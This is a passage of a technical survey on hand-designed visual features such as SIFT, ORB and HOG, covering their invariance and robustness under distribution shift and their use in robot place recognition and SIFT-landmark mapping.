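# From hand-designed visual features to convolutional networks in robot perception, and what was lost in robustness

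## What robots need from visual features, and how robustness is measured

A visual feature is a numerical description of an image, or of a small patch of one, that a computer can compare with other such descriptions. Robots use visual features to recognise places they have visited, to find objects and to work out where their cameras are. Until about 2014 most robots relied on hand-designed features, which a program computes by fixed rules that people wrote. The best known is SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform), which David Lowe published in 1999. Since about 2014 learned features have taken over much of robot perception. A learned feature is the output of a neural network whose weights (its adjustable numbers) engineers have fitted to training images. For most of this period the network was a convolutional network (CNN), in which each layer applies its own small filters at every position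 of its input.

The switch to convolutional networks brought large gains, for instance in matching night-time images to daytime ones, but also failures on images unlike the training data. How serious those failures look depends a good deal on the task and on the score used.

### Pixels, keypoints and descriptors

Subtracting one camera image from another, pixel by pixel, is not a reliable way to check whether both show the same doorway. If the camera has moved slightly to the left, nearly every pixel records a different bit of wall, and if a cloud has passed, all the brightness and colour values have changed. Lowe (1999), in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features*, observed that the commercial vision systems of the time depended almost entirely on template matching, which slides a stored picture across a new one and looks for the best correlation. This worked where a factory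 controlled the lighting and the position of the part. When rotation, scale, lighting and 3D pose can all vary, the program has to search through their combinations, which Lowe judged computationally infeasible.

Raw pixels can still be enough to recognise a route, even across extreme changes of appearance. SeqSLAM, which Milford and Wyeth published in 2012, does this by comparing pixel values directly over long sequences of consecutive images, so that many weak comparisons add up.

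Features address the problem one image at a time. A feature description should have some invariance, meaning that it stays the same when the picture changes in ways that don't matter, such as a rotation. Invariance is easy to achieve but isn't enough, because a program that returned zero for every image would be perfectly invariant and useless. The description must also differ between places or objects, and most of the design effort goes into making it both invariant and distinctive.

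A keypoint is an image position, such as a corner or a blob, that a program can find again in another picture of the same scene. A local descriptor is the vector of numbers that describes the keypoint's surroundings. A picture of 500 by 500 pixels typically yields about 2,000 SIFT features, according to Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*. A global descriptor instead sums up the whole image in one vector. To compare two descriptors $d_i$ and $d_j$, a program computes the distance between them or their cosine similarity,

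$$s_{ij} = \frac{d_i^{T} d_j}{\lVert d_i\rVert\,\lVert d_j\rVert},$$

which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way.

*Visual Place Recognition* (Schubert, Neubert and colleagues, 2023) explains that local descriptors often perform better than global ones but take more computation to compare. Many systems therefore use global descriptors to shortlist candidate matches and local ones to re-rank them. The second stage usually includes geometric verification, in which the program accepts a match only if enough keypoint pairs are consistent with a single camera motion. The standard algorithm for this is RANSAC, which repeatedly picks a few pairs at random, computes the motion they imply, and counts how many other pairs fit it. It then keeps the motion that fits the most pairs.

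### Four tasks

In visual place recognition, a robot searches a database of images of known places for one that shows the place it sees now. Mapping systems need this to close loops. When a robot estimates its position from its own movement, the estimate drifts, and recognising a place it passed earlier lets it correct the map. Place recognition also helps a robot find its position after someone has moved it, or in a street or cave where satellite positioning fails. *Place recognition survey* (Barros, Pereira and colleagues, 2021) lists perceptual aliasing, where different places look alike, among the field's unsolved difficulties. Researchers also disagree about what counts as the same place. Schubert and colleagues require two images to share visible content, while some others accept any two images taken from nearby positions, whichever way the camera faced.

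Matching keypoints to estimate camera pose requires more precise positions. Given two pictures of one scene, the program pairs up keypoints and computes how the camera rotated and in which direction it moved between the pictures. The pictures alone do not determine how far it moved, since a small scene nearby and a large one far off can look identical. Keypoint errors of a few pixels, which a place-recognition system can tolerate, directly affect the estimated motion.

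Object recognition means naming or locating the things in view, such as a mug that a household robot should fetch. Much of the evidence comes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs taken from the web rather than from robots' cameras.

The fourth task is control from images. A policy, usually a neural network, turns the camera image into motor commands, for example to move a gripper towards a cup. There may be no explicit matching step. The features are internal to the network, and a bad one is noticed when the robot fails at the task, for example by missing a grasp.

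### Three kinds of shift

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between the images used to train or tune a system and the images it processes in use. Test images are in-domain if they come from a kind of scene, camera or condition that the training data cover, and out-of-domain otherwise.

Geometric shift changes where things appear in the image and how large they look. For example, a drone flies back over a field it has mapped, but rolled to one side or at twice the height. Appearance shift changes the pixel values but not the geometry. A delivery robot that mapped a street on a July afternoon might return on a January night, when snow covers the ground and low light makes the image noisy. Domain shift changes the kind of scene, as when engineers install a network trained on street photographs on an underwater vehicle that surveys the seafloor.

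Domain shift is the most obvious threat to learned features, because the training images shape the description. Schubert and colleagues note that some learned descriptors do better in cities, others in natural surroundings or in particular regions such as Western cities. Hand-designed features also have settings that someone chose by looking at images. Lowe tuned SIFT on 32 pictures, including outdoor scenes, faces, aerial photographs and industrial images, and found that the kind of picture had almost no influence on the results. That is encouraging, but he altered the pictures by computer, with rotation, rescaling, stretching, noise and changes of brightness and contrast, and did not test real changes such as nightfall or winter.

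The difference between computed and real image changes also matters for learned features. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. It distinguishes synthetic shifts, which a program makes by altering existing images, from natural shifts, which come from new, unaltered images. Robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. A test with software-rotated images is therefore good evidence of robustness to rotation, but rather poor evidence of robustness to other changes.

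In the field, the kinds of shift usually occur together, but some datasets separate them. Nordland, for example, shows one railway journey in each of the four seasons with almost perfectly aligned frames, so it tests changes in appearance with hardly any change in geometry.

### The scores

Place recognition borrows two scores from information retrieval. Precision is the share of reported matches that are right, and recall is the share of the matches available that the system finds:

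$$P = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}, \qquad R = \frac{TP}{GTP},$$

where $TP$ counts correct matches, $FP$ false ones and $GTP$ all the matches that exist. Suppose a robot passes 100 known places, reports a match at 60 of them and is right 57 times. Its precision is 95% and its recall 57%. If the robot demands a higher similarity before it reports a match, precision tends to rise and recall to fall, and a precision-recall curve plots the trade.

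Older papers on mapping often report the highest recall at 100% precision, because one false loop closure could ruin a map. Schubert and colleagues consider this measure less important now that map-building software can tolerate some false closures.

Recall@1, which differs from ordinary recall, is the share of queries for which the top retrieved image shows the right place. Because the system must always answer, recall@1 does not measure whether a robot would notice that it has entered a place it has not seen before. Recall@5 and recall@10 count a query as a success if any of the top five or ten images is right, so they suit systems that check a shortlist with geometric verification. All these scores also depend on what counts as right. *Convolutional Neural Network-based Place Recognition* (Chen, Lam and colleagues, 2014) allowed an error of 40 metres on a long road dataset and about 3.8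 metres on a campus walk.

For camera pose the usual score is pose AUC, the area under a curve. *Deep Learning Reforms Image Matching* (2025) gives the common definition. For each image pair, take the error in rotation and the error in the direction of movement, both in degrees, and keep the larger as $e_i$. Then choose a limit of $L$ degrees and plot, for every angle up to $L$, the share of pairs whose error is no larger than that angle. The score is the area under this curve divided by $L$. For $N$ image pairs that works out as a plain average,

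$$\mathrm{AUC}(L) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{e_i}{L}\right),$$

which papers often multiply by 100. A pair with no error counts in full, and a pair whose error exceeds the limit counts for nothing. Take four pairs with invented errors of 1, 2, 6 and 30 degrees. Their AUC is 35 at a limit of 5 degrees, 52.5 at 10 degrees and about 64 at 20 degrees, so a pose AUC without its limit means little. Some papers also use a coarser approximation of the area. *SuperGlue* (2019), which introduced a widely used learned matcher, lists exact and approximate values separately, and the two are not interchangeable.

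Researchers mostly measure object recognition by accuracy or by top-5 error, the share of images for which the right label is not among the model's five best guesses. For control, the natural measure is the success rate, the share of trials in which the robot completes the task.

### More accurate, or less affected?

People may call one method "more robust" than another because it scores higher on the shifted images, or because it loses less of its in-domain score, which can be expressed as a relative drop, $(s_{\text{in}} - s_{\text{shift}})/s_{\text{in}}$. The two criteria can rank methods in opposite orders, as these invented numbers show.

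| Method (invented) | In-domain score | Score under shift | Points lost | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 60 | 30 | 33% |
| B | 50 | 45 | 5 | 10% |
| C | 90 | 40 | 50 | 56% |

Method A loses six times as many points as B but still scores 15 points higher on the shifted images. Suppose B is a hand-designed feature and A and C are learned ones. Both learned features have "lost robustness", since their scores drop more than B's, but only C is a worse choice than B for the shifted images.

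Taori and colleagues give a similar example, in which one model's accuracy falls from 80% to 75% and another's from 90% to 76%. They call the first more robust, although it ends up one point lower. That is a reasonable use of the word, but accuracy can also drop only slightly because it was low to begin with, as it is for a method that guesses at random.

Their remedy is a quantity called effective robustness,

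$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ are model $f$'s accuracies on the standard and the shifted test, and $\beta$ gives the shifted accuracy that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy reach. A positive $\rho$ means that the model holds up better than its standard score would predict. To estimate $\beta$ they had 78 ordinary models. A robotics paper that compares five methods cannot do the same, so comparisons in robotics mostly come down to the two raw scores.

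Whether the score or the drop matters depends on the decision. An engineer who has test images from the seafloor should pick the method that scores highest on them. The drop matters when the engineer has no such images and must guess from results on streets how far to trust the robot on the seafloor. The size of the drop also varies among learned features. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that on ImageNetV2, a fresh replication of the ImageNet test set, most ImageNet models lose 12 percentage points, while the CLIP models, which were trained on captioned pictures from the web, lose 6.

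### A short timeline

- **1999.** Lowe presents SIFT as a way to recognise objects in cluttered scenes. The fuller account of 2004 becomes the standard reference.
- **2012.** Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton win the ImageNet contest with a convolutional network, later known as AlexNet. The official results from ImageNet (2012) show a top-5 error of 15.3%, or 16.4% without extra training data. The next team, which combined SIFT with other hand-designed features, had 26.2%.
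- **2014.** Chen and colleagues present what they describe as the first place recognition method based on a CNN. On a 70-kilometre road dataset it reaches 85.7% recall at 100% precision, against about 51% for SeqSLAM.
- **2019.** *SuperGlue* uses a neural network to decide which keypoints belong together. It accepts SIFT keypoints as well as learned ones.
- **2023 to 2026.** Researchers build matchers on large pretrained models. RoMa takes coarse features from DINOv2, a general-purpose vision model trained without labels, and adds a convolutional network for exact positions. Its successor RoMa v2 uses the newer DINOv3. Du, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-View Feature Matching*, credit these models with strong generalisation across domains, but still count limited cross-domain generalisation among the field's open problems.

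## How SIFT and related features build in invariance

SIFT avoids the search through sizes and angles that template matching needs. It computes a position, size and direction for each keypoint from the image itself, then describes the surrounding patch relative to those three. When the camera rolls by 30 degrees, the keypoint's direction turns by 30 degrees too. This is called equivariance, meaning that the output changes in a way that corresponds to the change in the input. The patch has not turned relative to the keypoint's direction, so its description can stay the same.

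Most later software follows the version of SIFT that Lowe published in 2004. His 1999 version had the same main ideas, but it used 160 numbers per keypoint instead of 128 and had no ratio test.

### Finding keypoints at every size

A shop sign seen from across the street lacks the detail of a close-up, so the two can match only at a common level of detail. SIFT therefore starts by blurring the image $I$ by many different amounts:

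$$L(x,y,\sigma) = G(x,y,\sigma) * I(x,y), \qquad G(x,y,\sigma) = \frac{1}{2\pi\sigma^2}\, e^{-(x^2+y^2)/2\sigma^2}.$$

Here $G$ is a Gaussian, a bell-shaped set of weights of width $\sigma$. The star stands for convolution, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbourhood. The stack of blurred images is the scale space. The program then subtracts each blurred image from the next, whose blur is $k$ times as wide:

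$$D(x,y,\sigma) = L(x,y,k\sigma) - L(x,y,\sigma).$$

This difference of Gaussians has its peaks and troughs at blobs about as wide as the filter. It is close to $(k-1)\,\sigma^2\nabla^2 L$, where $\nabla^2 L$ (the Laplacian) measures how far the brightness at a point departs from its surroundings. That measure gets weaker as the blur grows, and the factor $\sigma^2$ makes up for it, so a large blob and a small one of equal contrast give equally strong peaks. If someone enlarges the picture $s$ times, the new difference $D'$ satisfies

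$$D'(sx, sy, s\sigma) = D(x,y,\sigma).$$

The peaks are all still there, only farther apart and at a larger $\sigma$.

A keypoint candidate is a pixel where $D$ is larger than at all 26 neighbours, or smaller than at all of them. Eight of the neighbours lie in the same layer, nine in the layer above and nine in the layer below. The $\sigma$ of the candidate's layer becomes the keypoint's size, and this step cancels a change of scale.

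Lowe sampled three values of $\sigma$ for every doubling of the blur. Finer sampling produced more keypoints, but they were less stable on average. After each doubling, the program keeps every second pixel in each row and column and repeats the process on the smaller image, which saves a lot of computation.

Many candidates are poor. The program first fits a quadratic function to $D$ around each one, which places the peak more precisely than the pixel grid allows:

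$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = -\left(\frac{\partial^2 D}{\partial \mathbf{x}^2}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial D}{\partial \mathbf{x}}, \qquad \mathbf{x} = (x,y,\sigma)^T.$$

It then drops the candidate if $|D(\hat{\mathbf{x}})|$ is below 0.03, on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1, because noise could easily create or erase so faint a peak. Points on a long straight edge are also a problem, since a little noise can make them slide along it. At such a point $D$ curves sharply across the edge and hardly at all along it. With $H$ the 2 by 2 matrix of second derivatives of $D$ in $x$ and $y$, the program keeps only points with

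$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(H)^2}{\mathrm{Det}(H)} < \frac{(r+1)^2}{r}, \qquad r = 10,$$

which means that the stronger curvature is less than ten times the weaker one. In one small example picture the contrast test cut 832 candidates to 729, and the edge test left 536. Neither test cancels a change in the image. They only make it likelier that the program will find the same points again.

### Giving each keypoint a direction

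Rotation comes next. At the blur level that matches the keypoint's size, the program computes the brightness gradient at each pixel around it, with magnitude $m$ and direction $\theta$:

$$m = \sqrt{\Delta_x^2 + \Delta_y^2}, \qquad \theta = \arctan(\Delta_y / \Delta_x),$$

where $\Delta_x = L(x+1,y) - L(x-1,y)$ and $\Delta_y = L(x,y+1) - L(x,y-1)$. It sorts the directions into a histogram of 36 bins, ten degrees each, in which strong gradients and those near the keypoint count for more. The highest peak gives the keypoint its direction.

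Sometimes two peaks are almost equally high, and noise could then determine which is higher. So for any other peak that reaches 80% of the highest, the program creates another keypoint at the same place with that peak's direction. Only about 15% of points get more than one keypoint, but Lowe found that the extra keypoints make matching much more stable. Even after he added 10% noise to the pixels, the direction was still right for 95% of the keypoints that the program found again.

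### The 128 numbers

SIFT computes the descriptor from gradients sampled on a 16 by 16 grid, scaled to the keypoint's size and rotated to match its orientation. It divides the grid into a 4 by 4 array of regions and makes a histogram of eight gradient directions in each, which gives $4 \times 4 \times 8 = 128$ numbers.

The histograms are designed to discard some information about position. A gradient can move by up to four samples and still land in the same histogram, so a slight tilt of the surface changes the values only a little. SIFT splits each sample's weight among the neighbouring regions and directions to avoid abrupt changes at the borders. Lowe took the idea of tolerating small shifts from Edelman, Intrator and Poggio, who modelled neurons in the visual cortex that respond to an edge at a given angle even if it shifts slightly. In their experiments with computer models of objects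 turned by 20 degrees in depth, this tolerance raised recognition accuracy from 35% to 94%.

Too much tolerance makes different patches look alike. Lowe tried several descriptor layouts on a hard case, a flat surface tilted by 50 degrees with 4% noise, matched against 40,000 stored keypoints. One histogram for the whole patch did very badly. Results improved up to the 4 by 4 grid. A finer grid or more directions could then make them worse, because the descriptor became too sensitive to distortion.

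SIFT handles lighting last. Suppose that every pixel value $I$ becomes $aI + b$, with $a$ positive. The constant $b$ has already cancelled out, because gradients are differences between pixels. The factor $a$ multiplies all 128 numbers equally, so dividing the vector by its length removes it. SIFT then reduces every entry above 0.2 to 0.2 and rescales the vector to length 1 again. This clipping helps because light from a new side can make a few edges on a solid object much stronger or weaker, while their directions change less. Lowe chose 0.2 by experiment, using pictures of the same objects under different lighting.

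### One patch, followed through

Suppose a hypothetical keypoint lies 40 pixels right of the image centre and 10 above it, with size $\sigma = 2$, peak value $D = 0.10$ and direction 20 degrees. We then rotate the image anticlockwise by 90 degrees, double its size, and change each brightness value from $I$ to $0.5I + 0.2$, which halves the contrast.

- **Position and size.** The blob is now 20 pixels to the left of the centre and 80 above it. It is twice as wide, so the peak appears at $\sigma = 4$. The peak value falls to 0.05, which still passes the contrast test.
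- **Direction.** All the gradients have turned by 90 degrees, and the histogram's peak moves from 20 to 110 degrees. An edge whose gradient pointed to 65 degrees now has one at 155. Relative to the keypoint it was at 45 degrees before and is at 45 degrees now, so it falls into the same bin of the same region.
- **Raw descriptor.** At the larger size the program works on an image with every second pixel removed, so its samples fall on the same parts of the scene as before. Each gradient is half as strong, because the contrast is. Three of the 128 entries might drop from 6, 3 and 2 to 3, 1.5 and 1, and the length of the whole vector from 30 to 15.
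- **Normalised descriptor.** Dividing by the length gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.067 in both cases.

In practice, the two descriptors are nearly but not exactly equal. A quarter turn maps the pixel grid onto itself, and a doubling moves the keypoint exactly one step down the pyramid of smaller images. A turn of 37 degrees and an enlargement of 1.7 times would require the program to estimate values between pixels. Rounding also adds small errors.

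The detector's limit of 0.03 is an absolute number, so the detector is not quite invariant to contrast, although the descriptor is. Under the same relighting, a fainter keypoint with a peak of 0.05 would have dropped to 0.025, and the program would have discarded it even though its descriptor would have survived the change.

### The ratio test

To match a keypoint, the program looks for the stored descriptor at the smallest Euclidean distance. It always finds one, even if the keypoint lies on a passing cyclist who appears in no stored image. A fixed limit on the distance works poorly as a filter, because some descriptors are much more distinctive than others. Lowe's solution was to compare the smallest distance $d_1$ with the second smallest, $d_2$, and to accept the match only if

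$$\frac{d_1}{d_2} < 0.8.$$

The distance to the second neighbour indicates how close a wrong match can come. Distances of 0.30 and 0.60 give a ratio of 0.5 and a good match, whereas 0.30 and 0.32 give a ratio of 0.94, which means the two candidates are too similar to distinguish. If the database holds several pictures of one object, the second neighbour has to come from a different object. In a test with 40,000 stored keypoints, rejecting matches with a ratio above 0.8 removed 90% of the false matches and less than 5% of the correct ones.

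The ratio test filters out ambiguous matches but doesn't add invariance to any change in the image. It also discards correct matches in repetitive scenes. On an office block with forty identical windows, the descriptors of the right window and a wrong one lie at almost the same distance from the one being matched, so the program rejects both. For object recognition, Lowe then required at least three matches to agree on the object's position, size and angle, a form of geometric verification.

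### What the design cancels, and what it does not

SIFT is designed to cancel the effects of shifts, rotations in the image plane, uniform changes of size, and lighting changes that turn intensity $I$ into $aI + b$. This works exactly only for ideal images, and SIFT still loses some keypoints in practice. In 1999 Lowe measured this by altering 20 images by computer and counting how many of about 15,000 keypoints the program found again.

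| Change to the picture | Found at the right place and size | Also with the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast raised 1.2 times | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| Brightness lowered by 0.2 | 88.5% | 85.9% |
| Turned by 20 degrees | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| Shrunk to 0.7 of its size | 85.1% | 80.3% |
| Stretched 1.2 times in one direction | 83.5% | 76.1% |
| Stretched 1.5 times in one direction | 77.7% | 65.0% |
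| 10% pixel noise | 90.3% | 88.4% |

A 20-degree turn eliminated about 15% of the keypoints, although in theory it should do no harm. This hardly matters for recognition, since an image has hundreds of keypoints or more and three good matches can be enough.

SIFT handles the stretched pictures only approximately. A surface that tilts away from the camera shrinks in one direction only, but SIFT's patch can only change size and rotate, not stretch. Stretching by a factor of 1.5 corresponds to a tilt of about 48 degrees. The histograms tolerate some of this distortion, and Lowe found in 2004 that on flat surfaces more than half of the keypoints still matched correctly at 50 degrees. He put the limit for solid objects at about 30 degrees, because their parts hide one another and shift by different amounts.

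Other detectors fit a stretched patch. Lowe cites Mikolajczyk's Harris-affine detector, which re-detected fewer keypoints than SIFT for viewpoint changes up to about 50 degrees but still re-detected nearly 40% of them out to 70 degrees. It was also much slower.

SIFT has no protection against some changes in lighting. Lowe judged that it could identify flat, textured surfaces under almost any lighting that gave "sufficient light" without too much glare, which is a demanding condition for a robot that works at night. In a test in his 1999 paper, Lowe moved the lamp from the upper left of a scene to the centre right. The program still recognised the scene, with 273 matching keypoints, but found no matches in some places where highlights or shadows had changed, such as the shiny top of a camera. Shadows also have edges of their own, so when a shadow crosses a pavement during an afternoon, its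 keypoints move with it and no longer mark a fixed place.

Night can even reverse the contrast. A window is usually a dark rectangle in a bright wall by day, but in the evening it may be a bright rectangle in a dark wall. This corresponds to a negative $a$, which the normalisation does not remove. All the gradients flip by 180 degrees, and so does the keypoint's direction, so the program reads the patch upside down.

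### The threefold limit on scale

In the formulas, a change of size cancels completely, however large it is, but on real images there is a limit. *Scale-Robust Localization Using General Object Landmarks* (Holliday and Dudek, 2017) counts SIFT among the techniques most robust to scale and states that it can localise reliably only when the scale differs by a factor of less than about three. The paper starts from this much-quoted figure rather than deriving it, so it is better to treat it as an estimate from experience than as a measured threshold.

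The paper compares SIFT with a hybrid method that uses a convolutional network to pair up object-like regions in two images, then matches SIFT keypoints only inside paired regions. One test measured how well each method mapped one picture onto the other in 31 pairs of phone photographs taken in Montreal, mostly with scale changes between 1.5 and 7 times. The mean logarithm of the error was 10.65 for SIFT alone and 9.34 for the best version of the hybrid, which makes SIFT's typical error almost four times as large. That version was chosen from 24 using the same 31 pairs, which biases the comparison in its favor, but 20 of the 24 did better than SIFT. On 40,748 image pairs from a car's camera, SIFT alone failed to produce a pose for 1,854, the hybrid for 785, and the network's regions without SIFT for 7,146.

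Since the hybrid uses ordinary SIFT descriptors, part of the trouble must lie in finding the right partner and not in the description. A rough count makes this plausible. Suppose that each image has 2,000 keypoints, spread evenly, and that one shows the scene three times as large. The close-up covers only a ninth of the area of the distant view, so only some 220 of the distant view's keypoints can have a partner. At six times it is about 55. All the others are distractors. (Holliday and Dudek kept a pair if each keypoint was the other's nearest neighbour, and did not use the ratio test, which might have removed some of the false matches.)

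In his own simulations, Lowe tested scale changes of more than threefold, shrinking images to as little as a fifth of their size. Each small image showed the same scene as the large one, and he searched the large image for the small image's keypoints, so all of them could have a match. But when a robot backs away from a doorway, its new image also shows surroundings that were out of view before, and keypoints on those surroundings have no match in the earlier image.

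### Changes to SIFT: DSP-SIFT and RootSIFT

SIFT also depends heavily on estimating the keypoint's size correctly. Dong and Soatto (2014), in *Domain-Size Pooling in Local Descriptors*, argue that SIFT's detector estimates this size too imprecisely and that its descriptor changes too much when the estimate is slightly off. Moreover, the best patch size depends on how much of the surroundings both cameras can see, and the width of a blob does not indicate this.

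Their variant, DSP-SIFT, computes the histograms for many patch sizes and adds them up:

$$h_{\mathrm{DSP}}(\theta)[x] = \int h_{\mathrm{SIFT}}(\theta \mid \sigma)[x]\; \mathcal{E}(\sigma)\, d\sigma,$$

where $h(\theta)[x]$ is the histogram of directions $\theta$ in region $x$, and $\mathcal{E}$ gives the weight of each size. In their tests they used 15 sizes, from a sixth to four thirds of the detected one, with equal weights. The result still has 128 numbers and needs no training.

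Dong and Soatto scored their version of SIFT by mean average precision, which is the area under the precision-recall curve averaged over image pairs, with 1 as the best possible score. The score rose from 0.275 for SIFT to 0.394 on 40 image pairs from Oxford, and from 0.453 to 0.537 on 400 pairs with computer-made distortions. A convolutional network of that year reached at best 0.316 and 0.506, with descriptors of several thousand numbers. Dong and Soatto had chosen the range and number of patch sizes using the Oxford pairs, so the smaller gain on the other set is the fairer estimate. Using the largest patch alone lowered the score, so the improvement comes from combining sizes.

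RootSIFT changes even less. Arandjelović and Zisserman, in *Three things everyone should know to improve object retrieval*, start from the fact that a SIFT descriptor is a set of histograms, for which Euclidean distance is often a poor measure because a few large entries dominate it. They divide the descriptor by the sum of its entries and take the square root of each. For two descriptors $x$ and $y$ whose entries each sum to 1, the squared distance then becomes

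$$d^2 = 2 - 2\sum_i \sqrt{x_i\, y_i}.$$

Taking the square root of each descriptor entry turns values of 0.16 and 0.01 into 0.4 and 0.1, reducing their ratio from sixteen to one to four to one. In a search through about 105,000 photographs for particular Oxford buildings, this raised mean average precision from 0.515 to 0.581 with almost no extra computation. Like Lowe's clipping, it keeps a few strong edges from dominating the match, but it adds no new invariance.

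### Different designs: ORB and HOG

ORB, which Ethan Rublee and colleagues presented in 2011, was built for speed. As the documentation of OpenCV, a widely used library of vision software, describes it, ORB finds corners with a fast test called FAST, ranks them by a measure of how corner-like they are, and repeats this on smaller copies of the image to cover several sizes. For the direction it uses the patch's centre of brightness. With $x$ and $y$ measured from the keypoint, the angle is

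$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}\Big(\sum y\, I(x,y),\; \sum x\, I(x,y)\Big).$$

ORB's descriptor is a rotated version of BRIEF, by Calonder, Lepetit and colleagues (2010). Each bit records which of two points in the patch is brighter, and the distance between two descriptors is the number of bits that differ. Calonder and colleagues found that 256 bits, or even 128, are often enough. That is 32 bytes or fewer, whereas SIFT needs 128 even at one byte per number. BRIEF alone is not invariant to rotation, so ORB first rotates the pattern of point pairs by $\theta$. The bits are more robust than SIFT's numbers in one respect, because they stay the same under any lighting change that keeps brighter points brighter, not just $aI + b$. However, noise can flip a bit when the two points are almost equally bright.

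HOG (histogram of oriented gradients) is not invariant to rotation. Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs introduced it in 2005 to detect pedestrians. Like SIFT, it counts gradient directions in small cells and normalises the counts against changes in contrast. But it doesn't find keypoints or align its grid to a dominant gradient direction. The detector places a fixed, upright grid over a window and slides that window across the image at several sizes, which handles changes in scale. If the image turns by 90 degrees, nearly every gradient ends up in a different cell and a different bin.

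This choice was sensible for detecting pedestrians, who are mostly upright, so the direction of an edge helps to tell a leg from a kerb. It would be a bad choice for a care robot that has to notice someone lying on the floor after a fall. A hand-designed feature tolerates the changes its designers provided for, but it is not necessarily robust to others.

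## How robots recognised places and built maps with hand-designed features

A single matched pair of patches is weak evidence of where a robot is, because there are always some wrong matches. To navigate with SIFT, a robot needs a map of where keypoints lie in the world and a rule for deciding when enough matches agree.

### A map made of SIFT landmarks

Lowe put SIFT on a mobile robot within a few years of publishing it. *Mobile Robot Localization and Mapping with Uncertainty using Scale-Invariant Visual Landmarks* (Se, Lowe and Little, 2002) describes a wheeled robot with three cameras set 10 centimetres apart. Each small image (320 by 240 pixels) gave about 180 SIFT features, and the program could match about 60 of them across all three cameras. Nearby objects shift more between the cameras' images than distant ones do, so the program could use this shift, called the disparity, to calculate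 each matched feature's distance. Each matched feature then became a landmark with a three-dimensional position.

As the robot drives, its odometry (the record of its wheel turns) gives a rough estimate of how it has moved. From that estimate the program predicts where each landmark should appear in the next image. It also predicts the keypoint's size. If a landmark's distance changes from $Z$ to $Z'$, its SIFT size should change from $s$ to

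$$s' = s\,\frac{Z}{Z'}.$$

The program accepts a match only if the feature lies within a 10 by 10 pixel region around its predicted position, its size is within 20% of the prediction, and its direction is within 20 degrees. It then computes the camera motion that best aligns all the matches, drops any that are still more than two pixels off, and recomputes the motion. It uses the result to correct the odometry.

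The program also updates the map as the room changes. Features that match no existing landmark become new landmarks, and the program deletes a landmark after 20 consecutive frames in which it should have been visible but was not matched. If someone moves a chair, its old landmarks are deleted and new ones replace them.

Se and colleagues drove the robot around a chair in a 10-by-10-metre laboratory. After 249 frames, the map held 3,590 landmarks. When the robot was back at its starting point, as judged by eye, its position estimate was off by about 4 centimetres. Most frames gave 40 to 60 matches. When there were too few matches, the program relied on odometry alone.

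### Finding the position from scratch

Prediction is useless if someone picks the robot up and puts it down elsewhere, which roboticists call the kidnapped robot problem. Se, Lowe and Little's *Global Localization using Distinctive Visual Features* solves it by matching the current view against the whole map with RANSAC:

1. For each feature in view, find the landmark with the most similar descriptor at about the same height. Many of these tentative matches will be wrong.
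2. Pick two tentative matches at random. The two landmarks should be as far apart in the map as the two features are in the robot's measurements. If they are not, at least one match is wrong, and the program picks another pair.
3. Compute the robot position and heading that would place both features on their landmarks. One match is not enough, because it gives two equations for three unknowns.
4. Use this pose to predict where every other matched landmark should appear. Count the matches that lie within five pixels of the predicted row and column and within two pixels of the predicted disparity. These are the inliers.
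5. Repeat, keep the pose with the most inliers, and refine it using all of them.

The number of repetitions depends on the share of wrong matches, $\varepsilon$. A sample of $p$ matches is entirely correct with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^p$, so the chance that at least one of $m$ samples is correct is

$$\tau = 1 - \left(1 - (1-\varepsilon)^p\right)^m.$$

If half the matches are wrong, two random matches are both right with probability $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$, so a trial fails with probability 0.75. Since $0.75^{17}$ is just under 0.01, 17 trials give a 99% chance of at least one good sample. If 80% of the matches are wrong, a trial succeeds with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, and the robot needs 113 trials for the same 99% chance.

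Larger samples make this much worse. A program needs at least five matches to compute the relative pose of two pictures from a single calibrated camera.

| Matches in each sample | Trials if 50% are wrong | Trials if 80% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (stereo robot on a flat floor) | 17 | 113 |
| 5 (two pictures from one camera) | 146 | 14,389 |

Se and colleagues calculated that, even with 98% of the stereo robot's matches wrong, 11,500 samples would take only about 0.3 seconds on a 700 MHz processor.

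### The number of inliers as a warning

Se and colleagues required at least 10 inliers before they trusted a pose. At eight test positions in the laboratory, the best pose had between 11 and 52. The average error was 7 centimetres and about one degree.

A rough calculation shows why such a small number can be enough. Suppose the robot is in a room it has never mapped and finds 70 tentative matches, all wrong. RANSAC still computes a pose from every usable pair. Another wrong match supports one of these poses only if its column falls within five pixels of the prediction, which happens by accident about 3% of the time in an image 320 pixels wide. Its disparity must also agree within two pixels, which happens about 20% of the time in a range of about 20 pixels. About 0.6% of wrong matches meet both conditions, so on average fewer than one of the other 68 will support a wrong pose. Even the best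 of 50 wrong poses will rarely have more than five inliers, counting the two matches that produced it.

The robot can therefore detect a failed localisation without knowing its true position, and can then stop or look around. At two of four further test positions, a single view gave too few matches. The robot turned from 15 degrees left to 15 degrees right, combined the landmarks it saw, and located itself with 32 matches at one position and 44 at the other.

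The calculation assumes that wrong matches disagree, which is not true on a façade of identical windows. If every match is one window too far to the left, they all support the same wrong pose, and the inlier count is high. A low count doesn't prove that the robot is in an unknown place either. Se and colleagues found that localisation failed when the robot faced landmarks it had seen only from very different directions. Still, dozens of separate matches provide a check that a single whole-image descriptor lacks, because comparing whole-image descriptors always produces a nearest stored image, with only one distance to judge it by.

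### Counting visual words

The laboratory map had a few thousand landmarks. A city map would have many millions, and searching them all for every feature in every frame would be too slow. In 2003, Josef Sivic and Andrew Zisserman borrowed a solution from text search, which can find relevant documents by the words they contain, regardless of word order.

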